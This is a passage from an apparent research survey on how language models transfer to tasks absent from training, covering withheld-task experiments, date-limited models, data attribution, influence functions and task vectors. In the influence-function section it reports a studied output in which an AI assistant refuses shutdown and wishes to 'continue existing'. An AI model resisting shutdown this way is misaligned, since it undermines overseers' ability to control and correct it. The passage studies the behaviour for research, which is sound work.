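All these experiments withhold tasks only from the last stage of training, so the model may have seen those tasks in pretraining. LaMDA-PT, the model from which FLAN was tuned, was pretrained on a collection of 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. FLAN's developers searched for leaked test examples and found no sign that they had much effect on the results. Their search would miss task contamination, where the pretraining data contains other examples of a withheld task, such as a logic exercise that asks whether a conclusion follows. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about their own work. A model tuned only on poems has still seen recipes if it was pretrained on the web.

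Using OLMo reduced the risk that the model had already seen instruction data in pretraining, because its developers had not deliberately included any. There is no such assurance for Llama 2. The pretraining data of either model could still include instructions and answers that people wrote to each other online.

FLAN and T0 therefore support the limited claim that *tuning* on some tasks improves performance on others. Testing whether a model can do a type of task that was absent from every stage of its training requires experiments that restrict pretraining too.

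### Can a model discover zero?

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld the number 0 from a model's arithmetic training. They started with a web collection like the one used for GPT-2, removed documents containing mathematical symbols, and converted most numerals to words, so "100%" became "one hundred percent". Just under half of the documents remained. They pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on this text, then trained it on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None of the sums had 0 as a term or as the whole answer.

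The model learned these sums but could not do new ones that involved zero, such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. Models without language pretraining and two open models with a billion parameters also failed. The two open models had zero in their pretraining data, but they had to learn new symbols for all the digits in this experiment.

The pretrained model improved quickly once its training data included a few sums with zero. With 64 of them (0.64% of the data), it got over 60% of the zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer such sums than an unpretrained model to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval 41 to 56). Learning ordinary language therefore reduced the need for examples with zero but did not eliminate it.

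The experiment does not isolate the concept of zero as well as the paper's title suggests. The filtered text still contained number words, and presumably "nothing" and "none". The symbol 0 also appeared in training as the last digit of answers such as 10, which gave the model some practice at writing it but may also have taught it that 0 never stands alone. When the researchers withheld each of the other digits in turn, nine was also difficult, while the middle digits were easier. In base 8, zero and seven were the hardest.

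Zeng and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a model may fill in a missing digit from its neighbours, and digits at the ends of the range have fewer of them. They found that when 4 or 5 was withheld, the model's internal representation of it resembled those of more digits than when 0 or 9 was withheld. If this explanation is right, researchers could predict which omissions a model will handle, much as Palatucci's classifier allowed predictions about new words.

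The models were tiny by current standards and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so their failure is poor evidence about what a large reasoning model could do. It does show that transfer can fail even when the change is much smaller than a new type of task, since the models had trained on addition and subtraction thousands of times.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Another way to restrict pretraining is to use only text from before a certain date, which excludes everything invented later. *Introducing talkie*, by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its makers wanted to know whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program.

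Models of several sizes were tested on the HumanEval programming problems, with 100 attempts at each. The prompts included other Python functions as examples, so this was a few-shot test. The models solved some problems, and larger ones solved slightly more, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That may reflect some understanding of inverse operations, but it falls far short of being able to program.

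Date-limited models do better on tests that need no modern knowledge. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They compared base models on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, all in cloze format, where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
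|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 7.24B | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie, 13B | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.55B | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Talkie's 55.8% on ARC-Easy is good evidence of transfer to unseen questions, because Talkie's training text ends almost 90 years before the benchmark was written. It is much weaker evidence of transfer to an unseen task, because schoolbooks of the period taught science by question and answer and included plenty of arithmetic problems like the one about the baker.

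Scores also understate these models' ability when the questions use modern wording. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite some HellaSwag questions in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

Some information from after the cut-off still reaches the models. Talkie, for example, has learned about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about events in 1918 and 1964, to journals that a library had dated by their first volume. When they asked the models about historical events, an instruction-tuned talkie showed real knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.9% of those after it, so the leakage is small. For weaker models, a low rate after the cut-off is less informative,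 because they recall little about any period.

Instruction tuning can expose a model trained on old text to modern influence. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first tuning examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and similar works, but then used Claude models to rate its answers and converse with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers made from the words of a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words, but Claude still wrote the instructions for their smaller set of about 1,000 examples.

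TypewriterLM learned to follow instructions to some extent, but no better than an earlier model trained on text up to 1900, which satisfied only 15.4% of the checkable instructions in one test. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, found that the tuned talkie struggled even with fill-in questions. Web text may therefore contribute more to instruction following than Hewitt's experiments suggest, since the models in those experiments were all trained on it. But the historical models were also trained on far less text, much of it garbled by scanning. In Levine's experiments, learning from uncorrected scans was only 30% as efficient as learning from human transcriptions.

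A cut-off date removes code, web forums, modern science and modern prose from the training data all at once, so a failure can't be attributed to the absence of any one of them. If an ability appears between two models with neighbouring cut-offs, there are somewhat fewer possible causes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces date-limited models of Polish, lists several sets of models with successive cut-offs, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. Removing particular documents from an otherwise unchanged collection narrows the possible causes further.

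### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning raises the same question for current reasoning models. Developers train them heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and hope that the models also improve on other kinds of problems.

The evidence is mixed. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) compared models after such training on mathematics, code or both. On average, the models gained 11.08% on mathematics and 5.82% on code, but lost 0.27% on tasks that depend on knowledge. Gains carried over between mathematics and code, which both have a strict structure, but not beyond them. This part of the study was observational. It compared existing models, so other differences in their training may have affected the result.

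Studies that train their own models disagree on details such as whether training on mathematics helps with code. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), it helped with logic puzzles but often made models worse at code. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), training on mathematics improved performance on code, while training on code did little for mathematics. The second study trained models to choose the best of several candidate solutions rather than write one, and the ability to spot a faulty step may transfer more easily than the ability to write a correct program.

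Format explains some of the failures. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that training on code improved an instruction-tuned model on most other domains. A base model given the same training learned rigid formatting, and the scoring program often could not find its answers to other questions, so its lower scores do not necessarily mean that it became worse at reasoning. Familiarity with the format can also inflate gains, as Wang and Heckel's adjustment suggested.

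Here again, "untrained" means only that the task was withheld from one stage of training. A model that improves at code after reinforcement learning on mathematics has usually seen a lot of code in pretraining. The new training may have taught it a general skill, such as checking intermediate steps, or merely made it use what it had already learned. Repeating the training on a base model with no code in its pretraining data would help distinguish these explanations.

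## Tracing a zero-shot ability to training documents

Researchers can start with an ability a model already has and look for the training documents that produced it, instead of withholding a task from training and testing the model on it. They can delete the suspected documents and retrain, compare the model's accuracy with how often certain words occur in its training data, or estimate each document's effect from the finished model. Deleting documents and retraining is the most direct way to test whether they caused the ability. The other two methods require less computation and can suggest which documents to delete.

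### Removing accidental translations

Radford and colleagues never tested their idea that GPT-2 learned to translate from scraps of French on English web pages. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) tested a similar idea on the training data of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. PaLM could translate even though its developers had not deliberately trained it on translations.

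Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training data for texts that mix English with one of 44 other languages, then used an embedding model to match sentences with their translations. They found over 30 million translation pairs, with at least thousands for every language. Only 0.34% of the texts contained a pair, but the researchers conclude that none of the 44 languages was truly zero-shot for PaLM. The pairs were also good enough to train a conventional translation system. One trained on 3.3 million of the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number from a standard translation dataset.

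The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on a sample of PaLM's data, rather than retraining PaLM itself. They then repeated the training with the translation pairs removed. To keep the amount of data constant, they replaced the texts containing pairs, about 0.5% of the sample, with other bilingual text. In further runs they also replaced the remaining bilingual text, and finally everything that wasn't English. The table shows zero-shot BLEU scores for translation into English, averaged over four languages with a lot of training text (French, German, Spanish and Italian) and eleven with less.

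| Training data | 1B, four languages | 8B, four languages | 8B, eleven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 | 13.0 |
| No translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 | 10.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 11.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

The smaller model lost more than half of its score in the four main languages when the researchers removed the pairs, but the larger model lost only 1.8 points. The larger model's loss could partly be chance. In the last column, the score rose by 1.7 points when the researchers removed even more bilingual text, which suggests that scores can vary by a point or two between runs. But the larger model also lost two to three points in several other comparisons, so the pairs probably did help it.

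The larger model may need the pairs less because it can learn from weaker evidence, or it may have learned from translations that the search missed. The search covered only whole sentences, so it could not find single-word glosses like the "parfum" example in GPT-2's data. The data meant to be English-only also contained some foreign text. The experiment shows that translation pairs cause much of a small model's ability to translate into English, but it does not show how much PaLM, which is 67 times the size of the larger test model, depended on them.

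A removal experiment is uninformative if the model could barely do the task to begin with. When the 1-billion-parameter model translated zero-shot from English into the four main languages, removing the pairs changed its score from 15.7 to 16.4 on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences that goes up to 100. The English-only model scored 15.1, so the original 15.7 probably reflects almost no ability to translate. With five examples in the prompt, the same removal cut the score from 30.9 to 18.7.

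The search was useful even without retraining. Briakou and colleagues noticed that translations in the data are often labeled in their own language, with "Français:" rather than "French:". Using these labels in zero-shot prompts raised PaLM's scores for translation out of English by 14 chrF points on average, mainly because PaLM then answered in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%.

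### When removal misleads

If a model trained without examples of a task can still do it, the model may have learned the ability from related material. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model still handled such phrases, apparently because it had learned from similar constructions.

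Removing documents can also change more than the ability being studied. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported certain facts. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names. For facts with rarer names, they also deleted sentences that mentioned only one. The model trained without these sentences got 261 of the roughly 660 facts wrong that the original model had got right, but it also got some right that the original had got wrong, so overall accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The researchers suggest that a model that hasn't learned about Warsaw can't wrongly give it as the Czech capital, which leaves one fewer wrong answer.

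### Accuracy and the frequency of numbers

Another approach is to compare questions that contain common and rare terms. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data. They counted how often each of a set of numbers below 100 appeared in the data, then had the model add it to or multiply it by numbers from 1 to 50. Their measure was the performance gap,

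Δ = accuracy for the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy for the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, although even the rarer numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. On addition, it got 88.2% right, with a gap of 16.8 points between common and rare numbers. The zero-shot evidence is thinner because GPT-J got only 5.4% of the multiplications right without examples, but the gap was still 18 points.

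Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with common and rare numbers. GPT-J's higher accuracy with common numbers is good evidence that it had no reliable general method, but it does not prove that the model recalled its answers. A number such as 24 can be common in the training data even if "24 × 18 = 432" is rare. A model might represent familiar numbers more precisely and so make fewer mistakes when it calculates with them. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply.

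The gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer. This larger gap fits recall better, but easy multiplications may also have common answers. A more direct test would compare equally difficult problems whose full equations do and do not occur in the training data. Researchers could also add the number 23 to the data in addresses and dates, then retrain the model. If the model became better at multiplying by 23, recall could not be the reason, because the added text would contain no multiplications.

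### Word overlap between a corpus and a benchmark

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, extended the comparison to whole vocabularies. They trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters on four collections of web text, keeping the training method the same. To measure how closely a collection's vocabulary matched a benchmark's, they computed the unigram cross-entropy,

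UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share of the collection. For example, a word that makes up 1% of the benchmark and one in 1,024 words of the collection adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 bits. A lower total means a closer match. On each of ten zero-shot benchmarks, models did better when they had trained on collections with a lower UCE.

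Because four collections are few and differ in much more than vocabulary, Kim and colleagues also changed the data within individual collections. They selected the 20% of documents whose words best matched those of seven benchmarks, then trained models on the same number of tokens from either this selection or a random one. In one collection, the matched selection raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks from 59.1% to 61.9%, but on four other benchmarks only from 42.6% to 43.4%. In another, it raised average accuracy on the seven by 4.1 points, or by 3.4 points after they removed documents that shared a 13-gram with the tests.

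This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers selected whole documents rather than individual words. A page with the vocabulary of a science quiz is probably about the same science and may include similar questions. A 13-gram search would miss any that reword a test question. The matching words may therefore have raised accuracy directly, or they may only have helped the researchers find pages with relevant content.

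The word-overlap measure failed to rank the collections correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. In arithmetic, the frequency of individual numbers predicted which questions GPT-J would get right, but overall word overlap did not predict which collection would produce the better model.

### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight, without retraining the model. For a document z, the formula is

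I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer under study, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z, meaning how badly it predicts the text. ∇ marks a gradient, which lists how a slight increase in each parameter would affect a quantity. If the parameter changes that make the document easier to predict also make the answer more probable, the document's influence tends to be positive.

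H is the Hessian, a table describing how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Extra weight on one document would move the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this difference.

Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇f = 2, ∇L = −1 and H = 4. The document's influence would be −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. If the loss curved ten times as sharply, so that H = 40, the influence would be 0.05.

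For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method to models with 52 billion parameters using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller tables. The researchers also ignored the parameters of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

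They found that influence was usually spread over many passages, so typical outputs did not come from memorising a handful of them. Larger models also drew on passages with a more abstract connection to the output. In one output they studied, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared short strings of words with this reply. One, for example, contained a sentence about a government that has no right to continue existing. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and another in which a man struggles to survive in a desert.

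### Documents behind facts and behind reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to study whether models solve maths problems by retrieving answers or by applying a procedure. They tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 maths problems without solved examples. The maths problems involved doing two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slopes of lines, and solving simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's full answer, including its working.

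A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the maths problems, the researchers found the answer to only two of the smaller model's questions and none of the larger model's, even when they counted answers whose steps were spread across separate documents.

Documents that influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence answers to slope problems with different numbers, while most factual questions depended on different sets of documents. Many of the influential documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. One was a short JavaScript program that computes (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). Documents showing how to calculate a slope were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all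 20 with the larger.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents rather than retrieving answers. To check whether similar wording was responsible, they tried questions that looked like the maths problems but required no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influences. They acknowledge that the layout of the working explains some of the overlap.

The absence of answers from the most influential documents is better evidence against retrieval for the arithmetic problems than for the slope problems. An answer that is not in the 5 million documents can't appear among the most influential ones. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. For the slope problems and equations together, they found only three such steps. The slope problems still provide the clearest evidence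 that models drew on procedures.

The sample may also have missed rare documents that matter a great deal for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, since a model would hardly need rare documents to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers. This argument is reasonable but does not extend to unusual or difficult tasks.

Even if the conclusion is right, it supports only a modest claim about zero-shot transfer. A page that works out a slope is a solved example of the task, so training on it is task contamination. The models seem to have applied a familiar method to new numbers, and Ruis and colleagues say their findings cover only transfer within the same mathematical task.

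### Do the estimates match retraining?

Nobody removed the slope pages and retrained Command R, so the study did not directly test its title's claim that procedural knowledge "drives" reasoning. To check their method, the researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, removed the 300 most influential documents and fine-tuned it again. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 23.05, compared with 22.15 when they removed 300 documents at random. In a similar test with a 7-billion-parameter model, removing influential documents lowered accuracy significantly more than random removal did. These results suggest that the scores identify documents that matter in fine-tuning, but they may not carry over to pretraining, which is much longer and more varied.

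Grosse and colleagues warn that, in neural networks, influence functions are poor estimates of the effects of retraining. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before that point. The estimates are better at describing small adjustments to the finished model, so they could miss a document that helped the model form some internal mechanism early in training.

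Other researchers are more pessimistic about influence functions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in the approximations, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data.

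Sindlinger and colleagues provide the most relevant test for pretraining, though only with small models and one training run per condition. They first removed a known set of sentences from the training data to confirm that a model had learned something from them. They then checked how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores came from that set. Up to 86% did for one grammatical pattern, but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. The influence scores also depended on comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which a researcher studying an ordinary answer may not be able to do.

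Some of the other highly ranked sentences may still have helped. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. These sentences may have taught the model which answers are common, but confirming that would require another removal experiment.

BM25, a standard search method that matches words, found the reflexive sentences perfectly but did no better than the best influence method on anything else. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also reports conflicting results across benchmarks. Part of the disagreement may come from what the benchmarks measure, since a search method can be better at finding a page that states a fact without being better at finding the pages from which a model learned it.

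Newer methods are meant to avoid some of these problems. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two altered versions of a model and ranks training texts by how much their loss differs between the two. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes an older alternative called datamodeling, in which researchers retrain a model on many subsets of its data and fit a second model that predicts the results for new subsets. Datamodeling is closer to a removal experiment, but the repeated training takes a lot of compute. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that such methods should be judged by whether they help developers make better decisions about pretraining.

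### Matching outputs to an open corpus

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler tool, which searches trillions of training tokens for the model's own words. It finds the longest passages of an output that match the training data word for word, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them.

A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model needed that document, since a stock phrase might appear in thousands of others. Like the string filters described earlier, the tool misses altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on programs with changed variable names. Each new name interrupted a match, so the tool often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15 tokens.

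*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to the moral judgements of the open model OLMo-2-32B and found little copied text. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. But a decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few of the copied tokens even if the model had copied every decision. The share of decision tokens that match the training data would be a better measure of how often the model copies its decisions.

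### When many documents each matter a little

Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the amount of information in the answer. A ranking of millions of documents with tiny scores explains little by itself, and the scores may not add up to the documents' joint effect. Suppose 1,000 training pages explain how to calculate a slope. Removing one would change almost nothing because 999 would remain, so each page would score near zero and the total could also be small, even though removing all 1,000 might destroy the ability. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* confirms that this kind of redundancy makes attribution methods less accurate.

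A ranking is more useful if researchers can say what the top documents have in common, because they can then test that description. For example, if the top documents explain slopes, researchers could delete all such pages from the training set and retrain the model. If it then did worse on slope problems but not on other maths, the pages would be a cause of the ability. Briakou and colleagues could run their experiment because a program can recognise most translation pairs. Documents that might teach a model to spot a flaw in an argument are much harder to identify, but influence scores, despite their errors, could suggest where to look.

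## How a model works out which task it is being asked to do

Researchers use removal experiments and influence functions to look for the training documents behind an ability. But a model also has to select the right ability for each prompt, and in zero-shot use it may have only a few words of instruction to guide it. Researchers have studied this step with probability theory and small artificial datasets, and by changing the internal activations of trained models.

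### Inferring a hidden task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) assume that every training document has a hidden concept that shapes the whole text. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer from the words so far what kind of document they come from. The same inference lets it complete the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

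If we call the hidden concept a task, the model's prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks. By Bayes' rule, the last factor is proportional to how common the task is in the training data (its prior) multiplied by how probable the prompt would be in a document of that kind (its likelihood).

Suppose there are only two tasks, translating into French, with a prior of 0.01, and continuing a story, with a prior of 0.99. The prompt has a likelihood of 0.2 under translation and 0.001 under storytelling. The probability that the task is translation is then

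(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.002 / 0.00299 ≈ 0.67.

Translation is the rarer task, but it is more probable here because the prompt fits it 200 times better. The probability of continuing a story is still one third. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability of translation to over 0.99. GPT-3's tendency to continue the opening of a news article as if it were a tweet looks like an error in this kind of inference.

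The theory was built for few-shot prompts. Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. This requires each example to give more information about the task than the joins between examples take away. These joins are unnatural because, for instance, a real biography hardly ever goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof also assumes that the task in the prompt is one of those in the training data, that the language model fits the training text perfectly, and that this text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple processes in which each word depends on a hidden state that changes step by step).

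The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a prompt with no examples. The formula still applies, but an instruction will single out a task only if similar wording occurs in the training data mainly alongside that task. This could explain why PaLM translated better when Briakou and colleagues replaced "French:" with "Français:", which was common in the translations they had found.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but not when the training text had only one concept. The models also failed when the prompt used a concept absent from training. In one variant of the data, prompts without examples did better than prompts with a few, possibly because the joins between examples were distracting.

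Researchers disagree about whether real language models reason this way. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers, the type of network behind current language models, closely imitated a Bayesian predictor. But *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to supply expert knowledge to statistical models, cites evidence that language models violate a requirement of Bayesian learning called the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing one more item. The formula may therefore be a useful idealisation rather than a literal description of the computation.

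### Choosing an old task or solving a new one

If a prompt can only select a task from the training data, a model can never do a new one. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with a problem simple enough to calculate the ideal answers. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and has to predict the sum for the next eight numbers. The researchers trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks, then tested them on tasks with new weights.

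They compared the models with two ideal strategies. The first knows only the training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. Task i gets a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If two tasks have errors of 0.5 and 2, they get 95% and 5% of the weight. This is the hidden-task formula again, and it does badly when the right task isn't on the list. The second strategy, ridge regression, calculates the weights directly from the examples, so it works for any task of this kind.

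With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved as if it used the first strategy and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved gradually towards ridge regression. The clearest change came at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra training on the same tasks made the model's predictions less like ridge regression below this threshold and more like it above. A smaller model had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold.

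The threshold roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of weights in the problem, although the range of possible tasks grows far faster. Stronger weight decay during training lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

Above the threshold, the model's training loss was higher than it would have been if the model had averaged the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior covers all possible weights. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that the model's prior is simply its list of training tasks, not against Bayesian inference in general.

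The new tasks were new only in a limited sense, because each was a weighted sum whose weights came from the same distribution as in training. The prompts always contained examples and never an instruction. Raventós and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks and count them, so nobody can say whether a language model's training data is above or below such a threshold. As in these experiments, more data may not help a language model with new tasks if it only repeats too small a set of old ones.

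### Finding a task inside a model

The other line of research looks for the chosen task in the model's activations. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token and updates it layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens by adding their output to the hidden state. A function vector is a direction in these activations that, when added to the hidden state, makes the model perform a particular task.

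Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, find such vectors using prompts that contain solved examples, like pairs of opposites. They keep the prompts that the model answers correctly and record each attention head's output at the last token. They then average each head's output over many prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one word and leaves what the prompts have in common.

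Next, they find out which heads matter. They shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task, then replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's causal effect is

p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt).

If replacing a head's output raises the probability of "cold" as the opposite of "hot" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect is 0.15. The researchers average each head's effects over many prompts and tasks and select the heads with the largest averages, ten out of 448 in GPT-J. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

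Finally, they take a different prompt and add the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French. A bare query is an input, such as the name of a country, with no examples or instruction.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | Bare query | With vector |
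|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These percentages cover only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can activate. The bare queries gave no indication of the task, so the low scores on them don't show that the models were bad at zero-shot tasks. On 34 further tasks, the vectors raised scores on bare queries to 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

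The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', adding the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations that contained the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding a vector in the late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow, rather than containing the answer itself.

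In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) put an irrelevant query after the examples and copied the hidden state of the last token at a middle layer. They then used it to overwrite the corresponding state in a prompt with the real query but no examples. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80% to 90% of the few-shot accuracy, while prompts without examples or the copied state reached only 10% to 20%.

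The researchers also inserted a vector that conflicted with the prompt. When the examples showed the model how to pick the last item of a list, but the inserted vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. This is strong evidence that the vector can determine which task the model does, even when the prompt's examples show a different one.

Most of these tasks are simple and have single-token answers. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that the method does worse when a model has to keep track of something. On two tasks that involved counting colours or fruits, vectors taken from prompts with 32 examples restored less than half of the few-shot accuracy. This may be because the models need to carry out more than one step, or because the inserted vector failed to restart the process.

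Li and colleagues also showed that activations that reveal the task do not necessarily drive the model's answer. A simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at most points in the prompt, but vectors that could transfer the task came from only a few tokens, chiefly the colon just before an answer. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adds that being able to identify the task from a model's activations does not show which parts of the task the model has grasped.

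Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 recognises a familiar task in a prompt or learns it from the examples. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies different attention heads for recognising and learning a task. The recognition heads attend more to the answers in the examples, and the learning heads attend more to the new question. A model may therefore do both at once. It is less clear how task vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that they are weighted sums of the examples.

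### Instructions and examples

Vectors taken from examples show little about zero-shot transfer unless instructions work in the same way. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) by adapting Todd's method. They replaced the examples with short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", and the shuffled prompts with irrelevant text or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50%.

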